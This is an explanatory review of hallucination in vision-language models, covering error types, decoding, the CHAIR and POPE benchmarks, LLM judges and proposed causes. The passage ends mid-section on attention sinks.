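# Hallucination in vision-language models: how it arises, how it can be induced, and how far decoding corrects it

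## What visual hallucination is and how these models produce text

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call these models multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). Visual hallucination is text about an image that the image does not support, such as a mention of an object that is not there or a wrong colour. Many of the methods proposed for reducing it leave the trained model as it is and change only how it selects words. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can cause these errors by slightly altering the image.

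*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. A photograph shows two men in a park, both trying to catch a frisbee in mid-air. The model's caption starts by correctly describing the men and the frisbee, but some sentences later it mentions a car parked in the background, which isn't in the photograph.

### Three kinds of error

The car is an object hallucination because the caption names an object that is absent from the image. If one of the men wore a blue shirt and the caption called it red, that would be an attribute hallucination, a wrong property given to an object that is present. If the caption said one man was handing the frisbee to the other, that would be a relation hallucination, a false relationship between people or objects that are present. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026),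 early research dealt mainly with absent objects, and later research also covered attributes and relations.

Counting these errors takes stricter rules. *HalLoc* (2025), a paper on locating hallucinated words in text, counts only the word "car" as an object error, because "parked" and "in the background" describe something that does not exist. It classes an object's position in the frame as an attribute ("a door to the left of the image") and its position relative to another object as a relation ("a mirror above the sink"). A fourth class covers a wrong setting, and would apply if the caption placed the two men on a beach.

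Other papers classify these errors differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) lists quantity among the attributes, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of objects at the object level. A caption that wrongly had three men catching the frisbee would therefore count as an attribute error under the first scheme and an object error under the second.

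Visual hallucination is different from factual error about the world. If the caption had added that frisbees first went on sale in the 1990s, it would have been wrong, but checking the photograph would not reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues call a conflict with the input a faithfulness error and a conflict with established knowledge a factuality error. The distinction is less clear when recognising something requires knowledge. Their example of a factuality error is a model that mistakes a picture of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, which could equally be described as misreading the picture.

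A caption that leaves out a frisbee that is in the image contains nothing false, so it is not a hallucination under the definition used here, but answering "no" to "Is there a frisbee?" is. Research on driving uses a broader definition. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure to report traffic that is present as a hallucination.

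In the most extreme case, a model writes fluently about a picture it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models questions about images in 20 categories without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, because a hallucinating model adds false details to an input it has received, whereas here the input itself is imaginary.

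### From image to probabilities

Most vision-language models combine a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. A 336 × 336 pixel image divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. One patch may cover part of the frisbee and another only grass.

The language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, and the adapter converts the encoder's vectors into the same space. LLaVA, an open model family that much of the research uses, does this with a projection, a learned mapping that turns each patch vector into one new vector. InstructBLIP, another open model, uses a Q-Former, a small network with a fixed set of learned query vectors that gather information from the patches. The language model then receives the resulting query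 vectors instead of the patch vectors. Developers usually train the combined model in two stages, first on pairs of images and captions to align the two kinds of vector, then on example instructions and answers.

*Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2026) describes the next step as joining the visual and text tokens into one sequence, X = [V; Q]. The visual tokens V come first, followed by the text tokens Q, which comprise the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The language model's layers then process image and text alike, and nothing in this arrangement forces the next word to depend on the visual tokens.

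Each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and attention is the mechanism that sets the proportions. For token i the layer computes a score s(i, j) for every token j up to and including i itself, and turns the scores into weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)), with the sum running over all m ≤ i

The layer then adds up vectors computed from those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Laid out as a table, the weights make an attention map. Here is an invented one with two image patches and three words:

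| | Patch: frisbee | Patch: grass | "Two" | "men" | "catch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – |
| "men" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| "catch" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The dashes mark later tokens, which a token cannot attend to. Each row sums to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. In the last row, for example, the 0.3 that goes to "men" is weight that the image patches do not get. Sometimes one column has high weights in many rows although its token means little, a pattern called an attention sink. A real model computes several such tables in each layer.

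After the last layer the model takes the vector h at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every candidate token w a raw score z(w), its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the text so far is "Two men catch a frisbee in a park, with", and only three tokens can come next: "a" with a logit of 2.00, "trees" with 1.78 and "people" with 0.39. Their exponentials are 7.39, 5.93 and 1.48, which add up to 14.80, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds relative to any other token by about 2.7. A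 decoding method can therefore change the caption by raising or lowering a few logits, without changing the model's weights.

### Choosing the next token

So far the model has produced only probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The table extends the example by one token, again with invented numbers.

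| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability after the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | car | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| a | 0.50 | fence | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| a | 0.50 | dog | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| trees | 0.40 | behind | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| trees | 0.40 | around | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| people | 0.10 | watching | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| people | 0.10 | sitting | 0.40 | 0.040 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Here it picks "a" and then "car", a pair with a joint probability of 0.20, and so produces the hallucination. It misses the more probable pair "trees behind", at 0.36, because "trees" is less probable than "a" as the first token. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the main drawback of greedy decoding is that it can overlook a probable word that follows a less probable one.

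Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. One run in five would then produce "a car", and one in eight "a dog", so the same model and the same photograph can give a clean caption on Monday and a false one on Tuesday. Three settings make the draw more or less adventurous:

- Temperature divides the logits by a number before softmax. At 0.5, the three first tokens go from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02.
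- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "people" drops out and the other two share its probability in proportion.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p. With p = 0.8 that means one token after "trees" but all three after "a", where the model is less certain.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step. With a width of two, it keeps both "a" and "trees" after the first step, extends each, compares the products of the probabilities, and returns "trees behind". It avoids the car here only because "trees behind" has the higher product. If "car" had a probability of 0.80 after "a", the pair would score 0.40 and beam search would return the hallucination too. None of these procedures checks a word against the photograph, so if the model gives a false continuation the highest probability,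 a better search will find it more reliably.

### Why the errors matter

Some of the highest reported hallucination rates come from radiology. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images to seven systems, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and LLaVA-1.6, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each system read every image twice, with and without the patient's details, and 74.4% of the 2,520 readings contained a finding that was not in the image. Specialised models had much lower rates in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), but that study defined hallucination differently. It counted only statements that no single frontal X-ray could support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, and classed a collapsed lung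 reported in a healthy chest as an ordinary false positive. Three radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They marked hallucinations in 5.4% to 17.4% of their ratings for four open medical models and in 0.3% for AIRead, a commercial model whose maker employs one of the study's authors.

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car slows down unnecessarily if its model invents a road user, while missing a real one could lead to disaster. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to test models that write out their reasoning before steering. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo v1.5 wrote of speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate,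 it finished every time. Its developers had trained it on real footage, so the unfamiliar simulator probably made the problem worse. A second model, ORION, invented things in 60% to 72% of pedestrian scenes, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Yet shuffling the words in a piece of ORION's reasoning barely changed its effect on the predicted path, which suggests that the content of the text mattered little. A high hallucination rate is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own, because it doesn't show how the text affects the driving.

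Blind users often cannot check the answer. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an application built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Of the application's opening descriptions, 91.8% contained no hallucination, but 22.2% of its replies to the 549 answerable follow-up questions were partly or wholly false. For requests to read text or graphics, the share was 34.6%, and the errors included wrong medicine doses. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The application reported none, but a friend standing nearby saw some. Without the friend, the participant might well have missed the mistake, since *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which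 blind people caught only about half of the errors in object detection.

In all of these cases, the models made errors without anyone trying to mislead them. An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has changed to make a model err, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang and colleagues computed such changes to make models invent more objects, attributes and relations while the quality of the writing stayed the same.

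## How object hallucination is measured

Researchers have to count hallucinations to show that an attack increases them or that a decoding method reduces them. Most studies of object hallucination use the CHAIR test, the POPE test or both. In CHAIR, the model writes a caption and a program checks every object it mentions against a list of what the image contains. In POPE, the model answers yes-or-no questions about one object at a time. Neither test covers colours, actions or other details, so many researchers also have a language model judge the text.

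### False objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which consists of two scores:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a model captions four photographs and mentions 20 objects in total. One caption includes a car that isn't there, another includes a dog and a bench that aren't there, and the other two are correct. Three of the 20 mentions are false, so CHAIRi is 15%. Two of the four captions contain a false object, so CHAIRs is 50%, and for both scores lower is better.

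The photographs come from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined every object belonging to one of 80 classes. A program splits the model's caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a fixed list of synonyms to match words to classes, so that "player" counts as a person. Another rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if any of the reference captions people wrote for the image mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues used both sources because using only one made the hallucination rates too high. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and the human captions left out many objects.

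To test whether the scores matched human opinion, Rohrbach and colleagues had crowd workers rate captions that five models wrote for 500 images. Combining CHAIR with METEOR, an older measure of caption quality, raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.27 to 0.30. The gain is small, but the workers rated how much they liked a caption overall, which depends on more than false objects.

The 80 classes leave out most of what a caption can mention. If the caption of the frisbee photograph mentioned a fence that wasn't there, its CHAIR score would not change, because "fence" is not one of the classes. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) notes that CHAIR also ignores errors in colours and numbers. The synonym list causes mistakes too, because the program can only match words that are on it.

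CHAIR also depends heavily on how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five models two prompts with almost the same meaning, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description".

| Model | Caption: average length | Caption: CHAIRs | Description: average length | Description: CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
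| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

Some of the increase occurs because longer captions contain more mentions. If every mention has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with three mentions has a 14% chance of containing an error and one with 15 mentions has a 54% chance, while CHAIRi stays at 5%. But in the experiment CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA, so a larger share of the mentions was false in the longer texts. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between length and hallucination, but the captions they studied averaged only about nine words.

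A method can therefore lower both scores just by making the model write less. Suppose the four photographs in the example contain 25 annotated objects, and the captions correctly name 17 of them. Recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention, is 68%. If the model stopped writing before it named the false objects, CHAIR might fall to zero, but the captions might name only 10 real objects, and recall would drop to 40%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR for this reason.

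CHAIR scores from different papers are comparable only if the prompt, length limit and decoding settings match. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 new tokens, so the model can make far more errors than in a nine-word caption. Decoding settings can matter just as much. Contrastive decoding compares the model's output on normal and spoiled inputs. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the improvement in CHAIR under this method to sampling that had become more like greedy decoding.

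### Questions about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the effects of prompt wording and caption length. They took 500 MSCOCO images and wrote six questions for each, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. The benchmark has three versions, which differ in how the researchers chose the absent objects:

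- Random: any classes that are absent from the image.
- Popular: the absent classes that appear most often in the whole dataset.
- Adversarial: the absent classes that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, the random version might include a question about a zebra, the popular version one about a person, and the adversarial version one about a computer mouse. The images are unaltered, so "adversarial" has a different meaning here than in research on attacks. Each version has 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended benchmark that adds images from two more datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

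InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in 2023, answered 88.7% of POPE's random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. It recognised objects that were present about equally well in all three versions, so almost all of the decline came from answering "Yes" about absent objects. Li and colleagues also found that its answers agreed with its captions, which mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it said were absent. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 5 of the 1,445 objects it said were absent. But POPE cannot detect an invented object that none of its questions mention.

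Because half of the answers should be "Yes", a program that always answers "Yes" has an accuracy of 50%. LLaVA answered "Yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions and had an accuracy of 50.8%. The main score that Li and colleagues use, F1, makes this behaviour look better than it is. F1 combines precision, the share of "Yes" answers that are right, with recall, which on POPE means the share of present objects that get a "Yes":

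F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program that always answers "Yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. A model that says "Yes" to nearly everything would therefore have a stable F1 under any wording of the question, which weakens one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues call POPE more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% under four caption prompts.

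Results for newer models show the same problem in a less extreme form. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models, including the two below. Each version contains 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones.

| Version | Model | Accuracy | False "Yes" | False "No" | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 94.4% | 107 | 61 | 51.5% |
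| Random | PaliGemma2-3B | 89.5% | 10 | 305 | 40.2% |
| Adversarial | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 81.1% | 506 | 61 | 64.8% |
| Adversarial | PaliGemma2-3B | 87.7% | 64 | 305 | 42.0% |

On the random version, InternVL2.5 was more accurate than PaliGemma2, even though it answered "Yes" for ten times as many absent objects. PaliGemma2 lost points mainly by answering "No" for objects that were present. On the adversarial version, where the absent objects are more plausible, PaliGemma2 was more accurate.

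Accuracy on its own can therefore hide a large difference in object hallucination, and it can also rise when a model sees no better than before. Suppose a model answers "Yes" for 1,450 of the 1,500 present objects and 450 of the 1,500 absent ones, for an accuracy of 83.3%. Someone then lowers the logit of "Yes" by the same amount for every question, and these counts fall to 1,380 and 250. Accuracy rises to 87.7%, even though the adjustment used no information from the images. The share of "Yes" answers falls from 63.3% to 54.3%, which shows that the model now says "Yes" less readily. Contrastive decoding can also change how readily a model says "Yes", so it can raise accuracy in the same way.

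POPE also inherits errors from the MSCOCO annotations. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each label. Among the questions whose official answer was "Yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. Among those whose official answer was "No", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. For example, annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people behind glass. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

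Label errors matter most for the strongest systems, which make few real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers that its system had given after a single look at the image and that POPE counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were dropped as ambiguous, and 56 were actual errors. Even with better labels, many models answer more than 90% of the questions correctly for both present and absent objects, so POPE can show little further improvement. The corrected set is also no longer balanced, and always answering "No" would be 58% accurate on its random version.

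### Language models as judges

To check a whole description, researchers can give it to a language model such as GPT-4 together with annotations of the image and ask which parts are false. *OPERA* (2023), a paper on a decoding method, follows a procedure of this kind from HalluBench, a benchmark that uses images from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed annotations. Two of the scores are ratios:

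HSR = hallucinated sentences / all sentences

HWR = hallucinated words / all words

Suppose a description has five sentences and 60 words, and its only error is the sentence "A car is parked in the background." HSR is 20%. If the judge marks all seven words of the sentence, HWR is 11.7%. If it marks only "car", as the rules of *HalLoc* would require, HWR is 1.7%. HWR thus depends heavily on which words the judge counts as part of an error.

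The score also depends on how results are averaged. *OPERA* describes HSR as an average over images. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) uses a similar sentence score on 200 Visual Genome images, but adds up the sentences from all images before dividing. If one description has one false sentence out of two and another has one out of eight, the average of the two ratios is 31%, while the combined ratio is 20%.

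These scores cover much more than CHAIR does. In *OPERA*, GPT-4 marks errors in quantity, colour, location, activity and direction. But it compares the description with the annotations, so it may mark a correct detail as false if the annotators left it out.

The evidence that such judges agree with people is strongest for short answers. *HallusionBench* (2023), a different benchmark from HalluBench, has GPT-4 compare a model's answer with a known correct answer. GPT-4's grades differed negligibly from human grades on answers from GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. They still varied between runs at temperature 0, so results were averaged over three runs. Finding every false detail in a long description is harder. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which searches automatically for inputs that cause hallucination, reports that GPT-based checking of individual claims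 agrees with people better than rule-based checking does.

A judge's scores can also depend on features of the writing unrelated to accuracy. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, GPT-4o scored LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions of 50 images on a scale of 1 to 10. A correction method called PAI received 6.15 for avoiding hallucination, slightly more than the 6.12 for the paper's own method. The paper attributes PAI's score partly to repeated content that skewed the judge's scoring. That explanation favours the paper's own method, but repetition is easy to check for and worth checking for when using a judge.

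Rule-based scoring also needs human checking. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with questions about things that were absent or unreadable. The researchers read the answers and noticed that some correctly quoted other text visible in the image, so they wrote their rules not to count these as hallucinations. Separately, they used GPT-4o-mini to rate the severity of each hallucination on a five-level scale.

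### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks test more than whether one object is in one image. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,484 questions that each require several images. A model might have to find the image with exactly three zebras, or say whether a red car appears in any of the images. Three annotators checked every question, and the researchers used a corrected version of the MSCOCO labels for questions about existence and counting. On average, the 29 models tested answered 36.1% of the questions correctly.

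| Task | Average of 29 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 49.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| Counting | 25.4% | 57.5% | 49.1% |
| Attributes | 32.4% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| Position | 37.3% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| All tasks | 36.1% | 64.4% | 63.1% |

The average is low partly because the other 27 models are small open ones, the best of which, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 49.1%. A score of 36.1% does not mean that the models hallucinated in the other 63.9% of answers, because a model can miscount zebras or pick the wrong image without inventing an object. On the existence questions, GPT-5 did worse when the object was small or partly hidden (78.4% correct) than when the scene suggested an object that was absent (88.6%). Its score fell to 55.3% when the number of images increased.

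Min and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from recognising objects or from combining information across images. They asked the models whether an object appeared in any image of a set, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers themselves. Every model did better with separate questions, so models sometimes recognise an object in a single image but miss it when shown several at once.

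*MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. (It is unrelated to the *Mirage* paper by Asadi and colleagues, in which models described images they had never received.) Dong and colleagues selected questions for which models perceive the image correctly but still reason wrongly. A model might correctly report that a cup is left of a plate and the plate left of a fork, then conclude that the fork is left of the cup. Looking at the image more closely would not correct that conclusion. They measure final-answer accuracy and factuality, and use a language model to score hallucination. They found systematic failures in spatial reasoning about complex relationships, such as geometric patterns that extend across images. Benchmarks for simpler relations, such as "holding" or "left of", mostly test whether the model has read the picture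 correctly.

Results for newer commercial models come from Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025 they asked students in a graduate course on AI for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models got wrong. Of the 235 questions in the final set, about 43 combine an image with text and require a written answer. Each model answered them four times:

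| Model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 44.2% |

The newer models are clearly better on these questions, but the set probably exaggerates their progress. Students chose questions that the leading models of late 2025 had failed, which put models of that generation at a disadvantage. With so few questions, the standard errors are about six or seven percentage points, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could be chance. The two columns can also differ widely for the same model. Gemini 3 Flash answered 83.7% of the questions correctly on at least one attempt, but only 64.5% of all its attempts were correct.

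Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, using reference solutions that the researchers had written. In a sample of more than 100 responses, some of which were generated images, it agreed with human graders on 96.6% of the text answers. Santelmo and colleagues found no substantial sign that it favoured Google's models. The benchmark includes arithmetic and logic puzzles as well as perception tasks, so its overall score is not a hallucination rate. Its 21 questions on counting objects in an image are more relevant. The best model answered 57.1% of them correctly, and many models scored only 30% to 40%.

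## Why models describe things that are not in the image

Researchers have proposed several causes of visual hallucination. The model may write what usually comes next in text, or name objects that usually appear together. Its visual features may be too coarse, or it may rely on them less as its answer gets longer. Several causes can contribute to one error. The car in the frisbee caption fits all of them, because cars are common near parks, background details are hard to make out, and the car appears late in the caption.

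Some evidence is correlational, meaning that researchers observed hallucinations alongside something else, such as long answers. Other evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers changed one thing, such as the image, and checked whether the answers changed. An intervention is stronger evidence of a cause, provided that it didn't change anything else that could affect the answers.

### The language prior

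The language prior is the model's expectation of the next word from the text alone. After "The banana is", "yellow" is more probable than "green", and a strong enough prior will make the model write "yellow" even for a photograph of a green banana. The test in which Asadi and colleagues left out the images shows how much a model can write without them, but a model may rely less on the prior when it has an image.

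A more direct test changes the image and keeps the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs, and asked five models "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Every model answered correctly for all the original images, but average accuracy on the altered ones was 25.11%. A tendency to answer "Yes" could explain part of this, since "Yes" was correct for every original and wrong for every altered image. It can't explain the results on counting questions, where about 75% of the answers gave the number expected for a normal subject.

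Larger models make similar errors. In April and May 2026, Lai and Huang tested six of them on 499 images that contradict common sense, each paired with a question whose obvious answer was wrong (*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, 2026). They also repeated the test with a false sentence supporting the obvious answer and an instruction to prioritize the image.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false sentence |
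|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% |

The prior doesn't account for all the errors in the first column, because GPT-5.1 scored only 64.0% on ordinary photographs without added text. In the second column, the false sentence made GPT-5.1 much worse, but the other five models improved, perhaps because of the instruction or because the sentence drew attention to the unusual detail. The wording also mattered, as GPT-5.1 answered 68.0% correctly when GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the images.

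Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measured the strength of the prior directly. Their models had to fill a gap in a sentence, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for an image in which the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. The researchers first ran each model without the image and compared the probability of its preferred word with that of the correct word:

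prior score = P(preferred word) / (P(preferred word) + P(correct word))

If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score is 0.86. Across 2,839 sentences, models given the image answered correctly less often when the score was higher. This held for all five models tested, which came from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 families and had 4 to 12 billion parameters. The finding is a correlation, and sentences with a strong prior might also have images that are harder to read.

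### Objects that often occur together

A model trained on many pictures of desks with a keyboard and a mouse may learn to mention a mouse whenever it recognises a keyboard. POPE's adversarial questions test for this, and InstructBLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on them than on questions about random objects. But a model is also more likely to mistake something on a desk for a mouse than for a zebra, and annotators are more likely to have missed a mouse that is in the image, so the gap doesn't establish that learned associations cause the errors.

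The invented objects depend on the image. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* gave LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 five different prompts for each image. On average, about 70% of the false mentions were of objects that the model invented under at least two of the prompts. If the errors were random, the same object would rarely recur across prompts. The repetition doesn't show whether the model inferred the object from the rest of the scene or mistook another object for it.

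*Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that removing the background from the altered images raised counting accuracy by 21.09 percentage points and lowered the share of answers matching the usual number by 40.58 points. The question stayed the same, so a prior based on text alone would not explain the difference. Part of the gain may come from legs being easier to count against an empty background.

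None of these experiments changed the models' training data. To show that co-occurrence in that data causes the errors, researchers would have to train the same model on two datasets that differ in how often a pair of objects appears together, then compare the hallucinations.

### Coarse visual features

The vision encoder can lose an object before the language model starts generating text. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to fit an encoder that accepts images 336 pixels wide, an object 100 pixels wide shrinks to about 8 pixels, less than the width of one patch. The language model then relies mostly on its prior and the rest of the scene.

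Giving models a closer view helps. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families on four benchmarks of fine visual detail. When a model became uncertain while reasoning, their program cropped a promising region from the original image and inserted it as a second image. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 percentage points on average. The crop adds detail but also points the model to a particular region, so the gain can't be attributed to resolution alone.

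Models often seem to have the visual information and still give the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues selected cases in which four models kept the wrong word from the text-only run even after receiving the image, then asked the models about the image directly. Each model confirmed that the right answer, such as soccer, appeared in the image in between 64% and 93% of its cases. But the models rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time.

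A model that always answered "Yes" would produce much the same pattern, because "Yes" was right for every question of the first type and wrong for every question of the second. But such a model would not produce the difference that Fang and colleagues found between groups of cases. When the image did correct the model's first guess, the same models rejected 53% to 61% of the false statements. Better visual features alone would probably not fix the remaining errors, since the models also have to rule out a plausible alternative.

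### Attention to the image in long answers

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that hallucinations tend to come late in long answers. Its researchers read a sample of answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

One proposed reason is that the image receives less attention as the text grows. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that image tokens become a smaller share of the sequence. LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens make up 92% of the sequence with 50 text tokens, but only 53% with 512. Every new word competes with the image for attention. But attention weights depend on each token's score as well as the number of tokens, so attention to the image need not fall in proportion to its share of the sequence.

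*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* tested whether length was the real cause. It recorded where in each answer a false object appeared, as a fraction of the answer's length. One condition cropped the image to a central square with about a third of the original area. The other added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked the models for other details. Hallucinations came earlier in both conditions.

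The longer prompt could have drawn attention away from the image, but cropping adds no text, so prompt length alone can't explain the effect of cropping. The paper's explanation is that the models ran out of things they could recognise and continued with plausible inventions. A weakness of the measure is that it is relative to the length of the answer, so a false object also counts as "earlier" if the model writes more after it.

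The paper also compared attention maps. When the models named real objects, their attention was concentrated on the relevant part of the image. When they named invented objects, it was spread out, and the maps for different invented objects in one caption resembled each other. The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction. Scattered attention might lead a model to invent a car, or attention might scatter because there is no car in the image.

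Interventions on attention have produced mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which amplifying attention to image tokens reduced hallucination, and others in which changing visual attention didn't stop models from favouring the text. Fazli and colleagues tried a different intervention on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. They saved the model's internal vector from the end of the prompt and mixed it into the vectors for later words. This produced lower CHAIR scores, meaning fewer hallucinated objects, than five other correction methods in nearly all comparisons. The result is consistent with models losing visual information as they write, but the saved vector also contains information about the prompt.

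### Why softmax produces attention sinks

Besides new words, attention sinks also take a large share of the attention that could go to the image. Each attention map in a layer comes from a separate unit called a head. The weights in each row of the map must sum to one, so a head must put attention somewhere even when no token is relevant.

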